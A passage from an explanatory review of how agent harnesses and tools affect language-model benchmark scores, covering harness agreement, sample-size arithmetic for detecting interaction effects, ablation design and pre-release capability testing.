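A share of variance has no sign, so we need the scores themselves to tell whether weak or strong models benefit more. On questions about long patient histories, switching from the ZeroClaw harness to Claude Code raised GPT-OSS-120B from 36% to 80%, Gemma 4 from 49% to 78% and Qwen3.6 from 67% to 86%. Models that started lower gained more, so the better harness acted as a substitute for ability. On web browser tasks, the same switch added 26 points for GPT-OSS-120B (which started at 0%), 7 for Gemma 4 (3%) and 15 for Qwen3.6 (32%), so the gains did not rise or fall steadily with the starting score.

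Some studies calculate how much of the variation in individual passes and failures each factor explains, which makes effects look small. If a tool raises the success rate from 45% to 55% and half of the runs use it, the variance of the outcomes is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the variance between the two conditions is 0.05² = 0.0025. The tool explains only 1% of the variance, even though it adds ten percentage points. Gringras reports that the type of harness explains only 0.5% of the variation in safety results, yet in the same experiment map-reduce moved two models by more than 16 points in opposite directions.

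*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines how well different harnesses agree about which models are best. It models the log-odds of solving each task, using results from 22 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, it estimates the agreement between two harnesses on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimates range from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on a test of reproducing scientific results. They are rough because each benchmark used only two or three harnesses, and the plausible range for the web benchmark is from nearly 0 to 0.58.

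More tasks can't fix low agreement. Let M be the variance in the models' lasting ability, I the variance of the interaction between model and harness, and *k* the number of harnesses in the test. Even with unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking can't exceed

M / (M + I/k).

If M and I are equal, the limit is 0.5 with one harness, 0.67 with two and 0.8 with four. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited extra tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. On the web benchmark, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. A test of whether tools help strong models more has the same problem if it uses only one harness.

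### Designing a test of the interaction

Zhang and colleagues propose a minimum of two models and two harnesses, with the same tasks, environment, scoring and stopping rules throughout. The same design works for tools. But with two models, uplift can only rise or fall, so detecting a hump takes at least three. More are better because, even if uplift had nothing to do with ability, it would consistently rise or fall with ability across three models one time in three. The chance is one in twelve for four models and one in sixty for five.

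The choice of baseline can reverse the result, as it did in the fault-diagnosis study. A good design therefore compares the tool being tested with the tools users would otherwise have, and preferably also with no tools and with a placebo like Bellam's.

Ablations also need to cover more than one model. Wang and colleagues built a harness with features they could switch off one at a time. One feature keeps a plan of the remaining steps in view. Without it, GPT-OSS-120B's score on the browser tasks fell from 18% to 0%, while Qwen3.6's stayed at 44%. A developer who tested only Qwen3.6 might remove the feature as useless.

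A test also can't measure a feature's effect if the feature rarely runs. Several popular harnesses summarise earlier text when a task gets too long, but at the models' normal text limits this happened in only 2% to 5% of runs. Wang and colleagues lowered the limit so that summarising happened more often. Removing the summaries then lowered Qwen3.6's score on the browser tasks by 39 points. Under the normal limits, removing them could hardly have changed the average, so researchers should report how often each model used the tool.

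Studies should also report how often a run produces an answer at all. On two of the four kinds of medical task, Wang and colleagues compared harnesses on the questions that every harness had answered. For eight of the ten combinations of model and task type, the scores differed by 2 to 6 points, while the share of runs that produced an answer differed by as much as 54 points. A tool that mainly helps a weak model finish may not help in that way with a strong model that already finishes every run.

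Running the condition without the tool twice also shows how many rescues (changes from failure to success) and harms (changes from success to failure) occur by chance alone. Suppose that among 100 tasks, 12 change in each direction between the two sets of runs without the tool. With the tool, 30 change from failure to success and 18 from success to failure. The uplift is 12 points, with 18 more rescues and 6 more harms than chance would produce. If the excess of harms persists in further runs, the tool must make some tasks harder, because a tool that never lowered the chance of success on any task couldn't increase the number of harms. Identifying those tasks takes several runs of each.

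Token use matters too, because two tools can give the same uplift but require very different numbers of tokens. When Wang and colleagues hid the medical calculators behind a search function, Qwen3.6 scored the same but used three times as many tokens. It kept calling the tools directly by name, and the harness rejected those calls.

### How many tasks it takes

An interaction is harder to detect than an uplift because it combines four noisy scores instead of two. If each score is the average of results from *n* separate tasks, and each result has variance s², then one score has variance s²/n. An uplift is the difference between two scores, so its variance is 2s²/n. The interaction is the difference between two uplifts, so its variance is 4s²/n.

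To detect an effect of size *e*, the effect has to be some fixed multiple *m* of its standard error. Solving for *n* gives

tasks per score for an uplift = 2m²s² / e²

tasks per score for an interaction = 4m²s² / e².

Measuring an interaction as large as one model's uplift therefore requires twice as many tasks per score. If the interaction is half as large, *e* halves and e² falls to a quarter, so each score requires eight times as many tasks. The experiment also has four scores instead of two, so the total number of runs is four times as large in the first case and sixteen times as large in the second.

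With success rates near 50%, s² is 0.25. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, which makes *m* about 2.8:

| Effect to detect | Tasks per score | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift of 10 points | 390 | 780 |
| Interaction of 10 points | 780 | 3,100 |
| Interaction of 5 points | 3,100 | 12,600 |

By comparison, SkillsBench has 87 tasks and the GAIA test that Żywot and colleagues used has 165 questions.

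Real experiments can use fewer tasks because they usually give every model the same tasks with and without the tool, so differences in task difficulty largely cancel. Repeating each task several times reduces the remaining chance variation between runs. But if a tool helps the strong model on some tasks and the weak model on others, the result depends on which tasks the benchmark includes, and only more tasks can reduce that uncertainty.

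Testing two models on thousands of tasks can show precisely that one gained more from tools than the other, but a general claim about strong and weak models needs evidence from many models.

### Testing models before release

Developers test new models before release to find out what they can do, including whether they could cause serious harm. Users may later connect a model to tools that the test didn't include. Measuring a tool's uplift on the current model and adding it to the next model's base score may not correct for this.

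Suppose the current model scores 20% without a tool and 30% with it, and the next model scores 40% without it. If the gain in points stays the same, the next model will score 50% with the tool. If the gain in log-odds stays the same, it will score 53%. If the tool does no harm and still rescues 12.5% of the model's failures, it will score 47.5%. These forecasts are close, but they all assume that the next model is no better at using the tool. If the rescue rate quadruples to 50%, the next model will score 70%. In Bellam's experiment, the rate at which models turned useful search results into correct answers rose more than fourfold between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters.

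Forecasting one model's uplift from another's has a mixed record. In the fault-diagnosis study, predicting each Qwen model's uplift from that of the next weaker model would have produced errors of 16.5, 19.2 and 41.0 points, and the last prediction would have had the wrong sign. On Humanity's Last Exam, uplift mostly changed by less than three points between successive Claude releases. An old ablation may therefore be a fair guide to a similar model tested in a similar way, but it is a poor guide to a much more capable one.

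A harness can also do so much of a task that the test no longer measures the model. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026), agents had to collect records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit a clean list. When the harness handled these steps, all seven models scored a perfect 1.0. When the models had to do the work themselves, four of them, including GPT-5, still scored 1.0, but GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0. These figures come from one task with five runs per condition.

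For a safety decision, the score with the best available tools matters more than the uplift. That score depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into finding a good setup. Starace cites a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. METR, which measures AI capabilities, spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning harnesses for two of the models it tested, and treats its results as lower bounds.

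Safety tests need the same care as capability tests. Gringras concludes that developers should test each configuration they plan to deploy, because a result for the bare model may not hold once it runs in a harness.

Testers should also keep trying tools that didn't help earlier models. Python worked poorly for the three weaker Qwen models, but Qwen3.7-Plus was best at finding the faulty service when it wrote its own analysis in Python.
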